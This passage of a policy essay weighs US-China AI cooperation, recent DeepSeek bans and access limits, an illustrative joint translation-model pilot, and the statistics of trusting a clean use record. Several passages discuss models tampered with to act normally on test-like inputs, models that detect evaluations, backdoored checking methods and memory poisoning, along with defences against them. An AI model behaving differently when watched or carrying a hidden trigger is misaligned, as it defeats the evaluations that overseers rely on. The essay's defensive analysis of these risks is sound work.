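Verification carries a fairly low risk of giving away capability because it confirms a claim that someone has already made. For example, confirming that a developer trained a model on a particular, known set of data reveals much less to a rival than finding out what data the developer used. But inspectors who visit a data centre might learn about its hardware and security. The partners could also hide a backdoor in the checking method and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest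 developing checking methods in public and paying outsiders who find flaws.

Protocols are written procedures, such as the steps to take when a model passes a danger threshold or the required contents of an incident report. Writing them together reveals little, because they record what both sides already know. The risk is political, since governments and companies use technical standards to favour their own industries.

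Shared infrastructure, such as computers and software for running experiments, serves so many purposes that a partner could use it to make AI more powerful, or could tamper with it. Testing models together raises a different problem, because the techniques good testers use to get the best performance out of a system can also be used to improve models. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into some products. Jointly written question sets carry much less risk than joint sessions in which each side gets privileged access to the other's systems.

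A shared translation model is closer to infrastructure than to a protocol, so the ranking counts somewhat against it. But most of the work around the model could fall into the two easier categories, since both sides would write a procedure for using it and verify that they were running the same version.

### What already crosses the border

Companies and researchers already use AI from the other country without any agreement between the governments. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) reports that Microsoft offers DeepSeek's R1 model on its Azure cloud service, and that Amazon's cloud service began to offer GLM-5.3, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai), in October 2026. The article also cites a December 2025 Bloomberg report that Meta had used Alibaba's Qwen, among other models, to train one of its own systems. Global Times is a Chinese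 state newspaper with an interest in showing that American companies need Chinese technology, but anyone can easily confirm the Microsoft and Amazon offers.

Much of this is due to price. In autumn 2026 DeepSeek charged $3.96 for a million tokens (short pieces of text) written by its larger V4 Pro model, while Anthropic charged $20 for the same number from its flagship, Claude Opus 5.5. The quality gap had also narrowed. In March 2026 the leading American model was only 2.7% ahead of the leading Chinese one in a ranking based on users' votes, according to Stanford's AI Index, as quoted by Global Times.

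Programmers share tools as well as models. In October 2026 a foundation for AI agents, run by the American non-profit Linux Foundation, added projects from both countries. One, from OpenAI, helps applications communicate with models. Another, from Alibaba, provides isolated spaces where agents can run. Engineers in either country can inspect both and use them together.

Xiao writes that defenders finally contained the OpenAI agent in July's attack on Hugging Face with the help of an open model from Z.ai. If so, a Chinese model helped an American platform recover from an accident involving an American company's agent, without anyone needing Beijing's permission. This is a single case of a company using whatever worked in an emergency, but it weakens the claim that one country's model is useless to the other for anything touching on security.

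Scientific research shows a similar pattern. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese scientists write more papers together than scientists from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as American authors' most frequent foreign partner and stayed ahead through 2022, though Americans wrote most of their safety papers without foreign partners. The data for 2023 and 2024 were incomplete and are left out of these counts. Xiao says Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, so collaboration may have declined since then.

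Both countries already have engineers who can install the other's models. Their work is not joint use, because the two governments have made no agreement, but it makes joint use technically easier. For a published model, the worry about transferring capability mostly no longer applies.

### Bans and access rules

Governments are moving away from sharing AI systems. On 24 July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security signed an order that removes DeepSeek from the computers of civilian federal agencies and bars them from buying it. The notice became public on 19 October, according to The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*. The order followed earlier bans by the Commerce Department, the Navy and several states. It also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek models, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems*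 (2026). It does not cover national security systems, which come under separate authorities.

Most of the department's reasons concern DeepSeek's online service. The company stores data on servers in China, its sign-up process collects personal details, and researchers found serious flaws in its iPhone app. A copy running offline on an agency's own computers would avoid all of these problems. But the department also warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other weaknesses, a risk that a private copy would still carry. Outlook India's *US Orders Removal Of DeepSeek From Federal Agency Systems* notes that these are stated risks and do not show that DeepSeek has passed on government data.

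The order treats a private copy much like the online service, so an agency would need an exception to use one. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) says agencies had 60 days from the order's issuance to apply for an exception. If that period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public learned of the order. Homeland Security must review the order every year, so a pilot that needed DeepSeek might have to wait for the review in summer 2027.

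Universities and companies remain free to use DeepSeek, because the order applies only to the government. In June 2025 lawmakers in Congress proposed going further with the No Adversarial AI Act, which would create a list of AI from hostile countries and a way for products to be removed from it. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened* reported that the need for research exceptions complicated such bans. A former official told FedScoop that the Treasury, which now leads the AI dialogue with China, had not needed to ban DeepSeek by name, because its existing rules for buying technology would have kept it out.

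Chinese users have grown wary of American models as well. China's national database of software vulnerabilities listed what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude, according to Xiao. The two countries have largely the same worry about each other's software, that someone has planted something in it.

American companies and officials also limit what China can get. In April Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because the model could find unknown security holes in software. The company gave selected organisations access to help them repair their systems. By July there were 150 of these organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request from a Chinese think tank. In June the American government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with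 more safeguards. It later lifted the limits on Fable 5 but kept the stronger Mythos 5 for approved American users. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that Chinese access might help defenders, but they advise leaving the subject off the agenda because it is too explosive in Washington.

These rules limit which models both governments could use. China publishes many of its best models, so Americans could run and inspect them privately, but American civilian agencies may not use the best-known one. The strongest American models are closed, so Chinese engineers could not inspect them even if Washington allowed their use. The remaining options are open-weight models from American companies, which the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan encourages, and models from a third country. The governments would also need a new legal basis for working together on AI, since the renewed science agreement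 leaves it out.

### An illustrative pilot

The following year-long design is illustrative, and neither government has proposed it. It uses translation because that task did best on the four tests.

1. **Choose the task and the hosts.** The two governments agree to use the tool for working translations of each other's newly published AI rules. One university in each country runs it, and a named official in each capital receives the translations.
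2. **Agree on a version.** Both sides accept one open-weight model that is small enough for ordinary computers. A model from a third country, such as one by the French company Mistral, might offend the fewest people. Each side calculates the file's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file, and they compare the two codes.
3. **Run private copies.** Each university keeps its copy disconnected from the internet. It can then test the copy as aggressively as it likes without telling the other side, and nothing that its staff type leaves the building.
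4. **Write questions with known answers.** Each month the universities draw 200 passages by lot, half from American rules and half from Chinese ones. For each passage they agree beforehand on one fact that the translation must preserve.
5. **Exchange logs.** Both sides translate all 200 passages and swap the results within a day. The logs contain the output, the settings, the file's fingerprint and every correction that staff made.
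6. **Stop when something goes wrong.** The pilot stops if ten or more translations in a month lose the agreed fact, if a fingerprint has changed, or if a log is more than a week late without an explanation. It restarts only after both sides have written down what happened.
7. **Move up after a good year.** After twelve months without an unexplained stop, the partners try translating invented incident messages, written in a hurry, with a new set of questions. They do not go straight to real alerts.

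One question could be based on California's law on incident reports, which requires developers to report to a state office within 15 days. A grader in Beijing would check whether the Chinese translation includes the duty, the recipient and the deadline, whatever its exact wording. Different graders should reach the same result on such a question, though they might disagree about style.

The limit of ten errors is a compromise between false alarms and slow detection. If the model normally loses the agreed fact in 2% of passages, or four out of 200, chance alone would stop the pilot in fewer than one month out of a hundred, and in about 9% of years. If the error rate rose to 6%, the pilot would stop in the first month with a probability of 77%, and within two months with a probability of about 95%. A limit of six errors would detect the increase sooner, but chance alone would then stop the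 pilot about one month in five, and the officials would soon learn to ignore the rule.

A frozen model does not get worse by itself, so a rise in errors would mean that the rules had become harder to translate, the graders had become stricter, or someone had changed the software around the model. Both sides translate the same passages, so the logs should help the partners tell these causes apart. If only one copy got worse, the problem would lie with that copy or its host.

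Unlike the translations, the logs would also give each side some evidence of the other's good faith, because each would have to hand over a record of its own mistakes.

### Where the pilot could break

The negotiators might never agree on a model. Washington could reject any Chinese model and Beijing any American one, and both might suspect that a third country had let the other's intelligence service tamper with its model. The fingerprint shows that both universities have the file the developer published, but it cannot rule out tampering before publication.

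The two copies might also produce different outputs without either side cheating. Different chips round numbers in slightly different ways, and a tiny difference can change which word a language model chooses. A Chinese university using Huawei chips and an American one using Nvidia chips could therefore get different translations from identical files, and somebody who did not know about rounding might suspect cheating. For this reason, the graders should compare the agreed facts and not the exact wording.

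Some passages have no agreed answer. A translation of "loss of control" may not satisfy both sides, because the American and Chinese glossaries define the term differently. The partners should move such passages to the glossary, with both meanings side by side, before either side runs the model. Otherwise, a government that disliked a result could declare the question unfair.

The model might behave well only because it is being tested. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* reports that version 3.0 of China's AI safety framework lists models that deceive their evaluators among its risks. A small translation model probably can't do this on its own, but somebody could tamper with it so that it behaves normally on anything that looks like a test question. Mixing the 200 passages into the universities' ordinary translation work would make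 them harder to recognize as a test. The framework is only guidance, and China's binding rules mostly apply to companies that offer AI to the public, so they probably wouldn't cover a private copy in a university.

A more ordinary failure would be that nobody uses the tool. The agreed version would stay frozen for a year while better models appeared every few months. Officials in both countries might quietly switch to a newer program while the universities kept exchanging logs about translations that nobody read. The pilot would then have become joint testing without anyone deciding that it should. To detect this, the partners could record how often officials opened the translations. They could also agree on a replacement model every six months, as long as each new version started over with fresh questions.

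Finally, either government could end the pilot during a quarrel about something else. Private copies let each side keep a working translator after the exchange of logs stops, but that also makes the pilot easy to quit. Beijing could suspend it as freely as it has suspended military talks, and Washington could end it just as easily by adding the model's developer to a list of banned suppliers.

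## What a record of safe use would show about the tool

If the translation pilot lasted its full year, each government would have a log of 2,400 translations, 200 for each month, with the mistakes marked. Officials would then have to decide whether the log justified giving the tool harder work.

### Ordinary error

The simplest worry is that the tool makes a serious mistake now and then, such as translating a duty as a suggestion, and that the log has missed this by luck. Let p be the probability of a serious mistake on any one use, and assume that uses are independent, so that a mistake on one makes a mistake on the next neither more nor less likely. The probability of n uses in a row without a serious mistake is then (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would have produced the clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out satisfies

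(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If a tool has been used n times without a failure, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The approximation is good when n is above 30. Three hundred clean uses support a failure rate below about 1%, and 30,000 support one below about 0.01%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons, who may think an operation is safe because they have not yet had a disaster with it.

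If the pilot's 2,400 translations contained no serious mistake, that would be evidence that the tool makes serious mistakes in fewer than one in 800 translations (0.125%). At 200 passages a month, translating 30,000 would take twelve and a half years. A computer could translate that many in days, but bilingual readers would have to check them.

The bound is the highest error rate that is plausible given the log, and the most likely rate may be much lower. Suppose an agency has 300 clean uses of the tool, and its human translators make a serious mistake in 0.5% of passages. Comparing that rate with the tool's bound of 1% would favour the translators, although the tool might well be better. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious bounds can lead to bad decisions, and recommends starting from everything already known about the risk. That is good advice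 for one hospital, but Washington and Beijing would start from different beliefs about the tool, and neither would have much reason to adopt the other's.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5, given tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running tasks from the first third a thousand more times would add a thousand successes but no information about the other tasks. The pilot should therefore count different kinds of passage. If half of the 2,400 passages were near-copies of standard legal clauses, the log would be much weaker evidence than its length suggests.

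According to a note by one of the organisation's researchers, published by METR (2026), measuring performance at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, which is the number the rule of three gives. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could contain errors, because a perfect model would appear to fail 2% of the time on a test with 2% broken tasks. Broken tasks are common. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on only 26 of a set of 50 airline customer-service tasks, because earlier reviewers had found errors in the other 24.

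### Harder tasks

The rule of three applies only to uses like the ones in the log. In the pilot's next stage, the tool would translate invented incident messages, and it might one day translate real ones.

An AI agent can be much less reliable on long tasks than on short ones. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open-weight models 23,392 times on 396 tasks, grouped by how long each would take a person. The models succeeded on average in 76% of attempts at tasks of up to five minutes and 52% of attempts at tasks of two hours or more. Mistral Nemo, a model small enough for ordinary computers, fell from 54% to 8%. GLM-4.5 Air narrowly led on the shortest tasks, at 95%, but dropped to 67% on the longest, well behind three models it had beaten. A government that chose a tool for its record on short, easy tasks could therefore pick the wrong one for longer work.

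The kind of work also made a large difference. Scores for editing code, which gave credit for partly finished tasks, fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while scores for processing documents fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. This is encouraging for the pilot because translation is more like processing documents than editing code. But the documents were mostly spreadsheets, reports and technical specifications, and none of the tasks was urgent.

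Two other studies found that models do worse as the work gets longer. In *Staying on Task* (2026), models' average performance fell by 62.8% when the text they had to handle grew from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that the share of correct steps in long runs fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, and that agents rarely recovered after their first error. A program that translated one short warning would avoid both problems, but they could arise if it also compared the warning with weeks of earlier messages and computer records.

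The wording of a request also affects how reliably a tool works. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between 2024 and 2026 and found that many still had trouble when someone rephrased an instruction without changing its meaning, although they handled technical faults such as a failed connection well. Agents that could do a task often failed when they tried it again, and reliability had improved only slightly over two years in which ability improved rapidly. A regulation and a duty officer's hurried message can give the same deadline in very different words, so a tool that handles the first might mishandle the second.

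Users who need high reliability also have to give the tool shorter tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 12 hours. For an 80% chance, the tasks can take a person only about 70 minutes. METR publishes no figure for 99%, roughly the success rate at which a government would start to be interested.

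None of these studies compared routine text with crisis text. They make it unsafe to assume that the rate in the log would hold for incident messages, but they do not show how much worse the tool would do on them.

### New versions

A record of safe use applies only to the version of the tool that produced it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence of reliability holds only for the exact configuration that engineers measured, including the instructions, tools and workflow around the model. If any of these changes, they want engineers to retest the affected parts.

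A record of safe use should still count for something after an update, because most updates probably do not make a program worse. Engineers who assess self-driving cars also have to decide how much an earlier record should count, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites several studies of how far safe operation before a change is evidence that the changed vehicle is safe.

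Suppose officials think there is a 95% chance that an update to the translation model did no harm and a 5% chance that the new version makes a serious mistake in 2% of passages. The chance of a harmful update adds 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate they should expect, which is almost as much as the worst rate that a clean year with the old version left plausible. They could reduce this risk with a fairly small test. A version that bad would get through 150 new passages without a serious mistake only about 5% of the time, so a clean result would cut the chance of a harmful update from 5% to about 0.25%. Smaller faults would take many more passages to rule out.

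If the pilot's partners replaced their model every six months, each version would translate only 1,200 passages, and an error-free record would support a claim that its error rate is below 0.25%. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 error-free passages, so no version would translate enough, even if the pilot ran for twenty years. The partners could check more passages each month, or use new models for daily work and keep an older one with a longer record for more important messages.

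### Failures that easy work cannot reveal

Ordinary faults turn up more or less at random, but a tool could also work well in every logged use and still fail in rare conditions. Some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Pan and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can tamper with the information an AI agent stores to steer its later actions.

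Let p be the tool's failure rate in low-stakes uses and q its failure rate in high-stakes ones. The probability of n clean low-stakes uses is (1 − p)^n, as before, which doesn't depend on q. Two tools with the same p are therefore equally likely to produce a clean log, even if one never fails in a crisis and the other always does. An official who initially saw a 2% chance that somebody had sabotaged the tool to fail in a crisis should still see a 2% chance after 300 clean translations, or after 30 million. The rule of three also puts no limit on q, because the log contains no high-stakes uses.

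A good average can hide such a failure. If one message in 10,000 concerned a real emergency and the tool mistranslated all of those but no others, its failure rate would be 0.01%. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time could cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

An honest tool could fail in the same way, simply because incident messages read so little like regulations.

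A record of safe low-stakes use is evidence of safety in high-stakes use only if the tool behaves the same way in both, and the record cannot show that it does. Officials would need other evidence, such as knowledge of who built the model or tests on messages that resemble real high-stakes ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about software in general, that a long run without failure can have explanations other than reliability and an assessor needs additional evidence to rule them out.

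### Making a record worth more

Freezing the model version lets the partners combine results from different months. Given Pan and colleagues' point about configurations, the partners should also freeze the instructions and the software around the model. Freezing does not fix any flaws the model file already had when they chose it.

Each side can then try to make its own copy fail. Reliability engineers call this accelerated testing. They feed a system corrupted or unusual input, or make its tools fail, so that rare faults appear sooner. Suppose the tool makes a serious mistake in one of every 10,000 ordinary passages, but in one of every 50 hurried messages full of abbreviations. A tester would need about 30,000 ordinary passages to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one serious mistake, but only about 150 hurried messages. Because the copies are private, the Chinese side could use real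 messages from past emergencies without showing them to anyone in Washington.

Adversarial testing can find faults but cannot show that none exist, since testers try only what they think of. Both sides run the same file, so any weakness that Beijing's testers find is also in Washington's copy, and the testers would be tempted to save it for later instead of reporting it. A prompt report would be evidence about the tool and also about Beijing's intentions, which is the kind of evidence that matters in Kydd's theory.

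Questions whose answers only one side knows guard against a different danger, that somebody has prepared the model for the agreed test. Each government could write 200 passages of its own every year and lock the answers away until its copy had translated them. Suppose the tool made two mistakes in 200 agreed passages and 12 in 200 secret ones. If both sets were equally hard, chance would produce a gap that large in that direction less than 1% of the time. Officials would still have to consider whether the secret passages were harder. A government could not easily use its results to convince its partner, because a question loses much of its usefulness once the other side has seen it. It could send the partner a digital fingerprint of the answer sheet beforehand and the sheet itself afterwards. This would at least prove that nobody had rewritten the answers to suit the result.

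Making the tasks gradually harder would bring the logged use closer to the use that officials care about. The steps would have to be small. In Khanal and colleagues' study, Mistral Nemo's success rate fell from 54% to 12% at the first increase in length, to tasks of five to thirty minutes. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation should set minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a trial into real work, as aviation authorities do before an aircraft system enters service. The two governments would do well to agree on the scores before seeing any results, when neither knows which score would suit it. Even so, the record would not show how the tool performs in a real emergency, because every emergency in it would be invented.

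The partners could make that last step less dangerous by running the tool silently. When a real warning came through the incident channel, officials would act on a human translation while the tool translated the same message separately. This would test the tool on the most serious messages without its mistakes doing any harm. It seems to me the most useful test, but real warnings are rare. Ten clean translations of real warnings would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 26%. (The rule of three, which is less accurate for small samples, gives 30%.) Silent running would also fail to catch a tool that behaved differently when officials relied on it.

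Finally, the partners could publish the tool's failures, so that outsiders could look for patterns and other users of the same open-weight model could add their own. A list of failures means little without the number of uses. Pan and colleagues studied 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 on which self-driving cars from four companies dropped out of autonomous mode on California's roads. The companies ranked differently by number of events than by events per mile. Waymo's rate seemed to be falling slightly, but the fall was no longer distinguishable from chance once the researchers allowed for the events varying more than a simple model predicts.

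Published reports of failures cover only those that somebody noticed and was willing to admit. They also help attackers, so the partners would want to fix a serious weakness before describing it. The fix would create a new version of the tool, and the partners would have to start most of the record again.

### The tool and the people who run it

Each entry in the log also depends on the people who chose the passage, ran the tool, checked the answer and sent the result. A log with no errors could mean that the tool is good, that the checkers are careless, or that someone left out the bad results.

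Planted errors would help distinguish a good tool from careless checkers. Each month the organisers could add a few deliberately wrong translations to the pile. If the readers caught 45 out of 50, a clean log would be nearly as strong evidence as it seemed. If they caught only five, they would be missing about nine in ten real mistakes, and the 2,400 translations would support only the claim that the error rate is below 1.25%, not below 0.125%.

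Replaying the log would help guard against missing or altered results. Since both sides use the same frozen version, Washington could run the passages in Beijing's log through its own copy and check whether it produced the same agreed facts. The two sides also draw the passages by lot, so neither could leave out the difficult ones. Washington would not have to trust the clerks in Beijing on this point. Evidence that the clerks were scrupulous would reflect well on them, but it would add nothing to what the replay had already established about the model.

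Human reviewers can also make a tool look better than it is. Suppose it makes a serious mistake in 2% of passages and reviewers correct nine out of ten before the translations are sent out. Officials reading the finished texts would find mistakes in only 0.2% of passages and might credit the tool. In a crisis, somebody might skip the review to save half an hour, and the error rate would rise tenfold. Rabanser and colleagues make the same distinction between assistance and automation. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable on its own. The log should therefore keep the tool's first output separate from the corrected text, to show how the tool performs alone and with reviewers.

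### Human advisers and older instruments

One could object that governments would never trust anyone if they required this much evidence. By the rule of three, an interpreter who has worked through 30 tense meetings without a serious mistake has shown only that their error rate is below about 10%. Ambassadors are often appointed without ever having handled a crisis, and governments trust both without requiring a record of 30,000 clean uses.

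Governments do not rely on a human interpreter's record alone. They know the interpreter's training, can ask why a sentence was translated as it was, and can expect an interpreter who is unsure of a word to stop and ask. A disloyal interpreter is a closer parallel to a tampered tool, because a spy can work faultlessly for years. Governments therefore do not treat faultless work as proof of loyalty, but vet people, limit what each can see and require a second person for some decisions. At a summit, each leader normally brings an interpreter, so neither side has to depend on the other's. A shared tool removes some of that protection unless each government keeps its own translators.

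Older tools make a stronger case for the objection. Rabanser and colleagues note that American aviation authorities aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Supporting that rate from a clean record alone would require a single aircraft to fly for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) describes even a few million hours of testing as barely plausible, yet passengers still fly.

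*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) describes how assessors supplement a record of failure-free operation with confidence, based on the standards the designers followed, that the software has no faults. If officials know nothing about a tool and consider every failure rate equally likely, 2,400 failure-free uses give only about an even chance that the next 2,400 will also be failure-free. If they were already 90% sure that the tool had no faults, the same record would raise that chance above 99.99%.

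Some of this confidence is judgement, as the objection says, and Littlewood and Strigini proposed experiments to test their theory of how standards justify it. But engineers can argue from a conventional program's design that a fault is absent. Nobody can yet do that for a large language model, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from a specification that engineers could check line by line. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* found no model with perfect per-step reliability on any nontrivial task. So the 90% would be closer to zero, and officials would have to rely mostly on the record and on checks outside the model.

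A tool can be tested more thoroughly than an interpreter on routine work. It can translate the same 2,400 passages again next month, under the same conditions, while strangers try to confuse it. If it did well, it would have a better record for ordinary translation than most people ever acquire. But copies of the tool would be more likely than human translators to make the same mistakes. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If two human translators each independently missed one warning in 100, both would miss the same one about once in 10,000. Two copies of one model might both miss it nearly once in 100, so if both capitals used that model, matching translations would be weak evidence that either was right.
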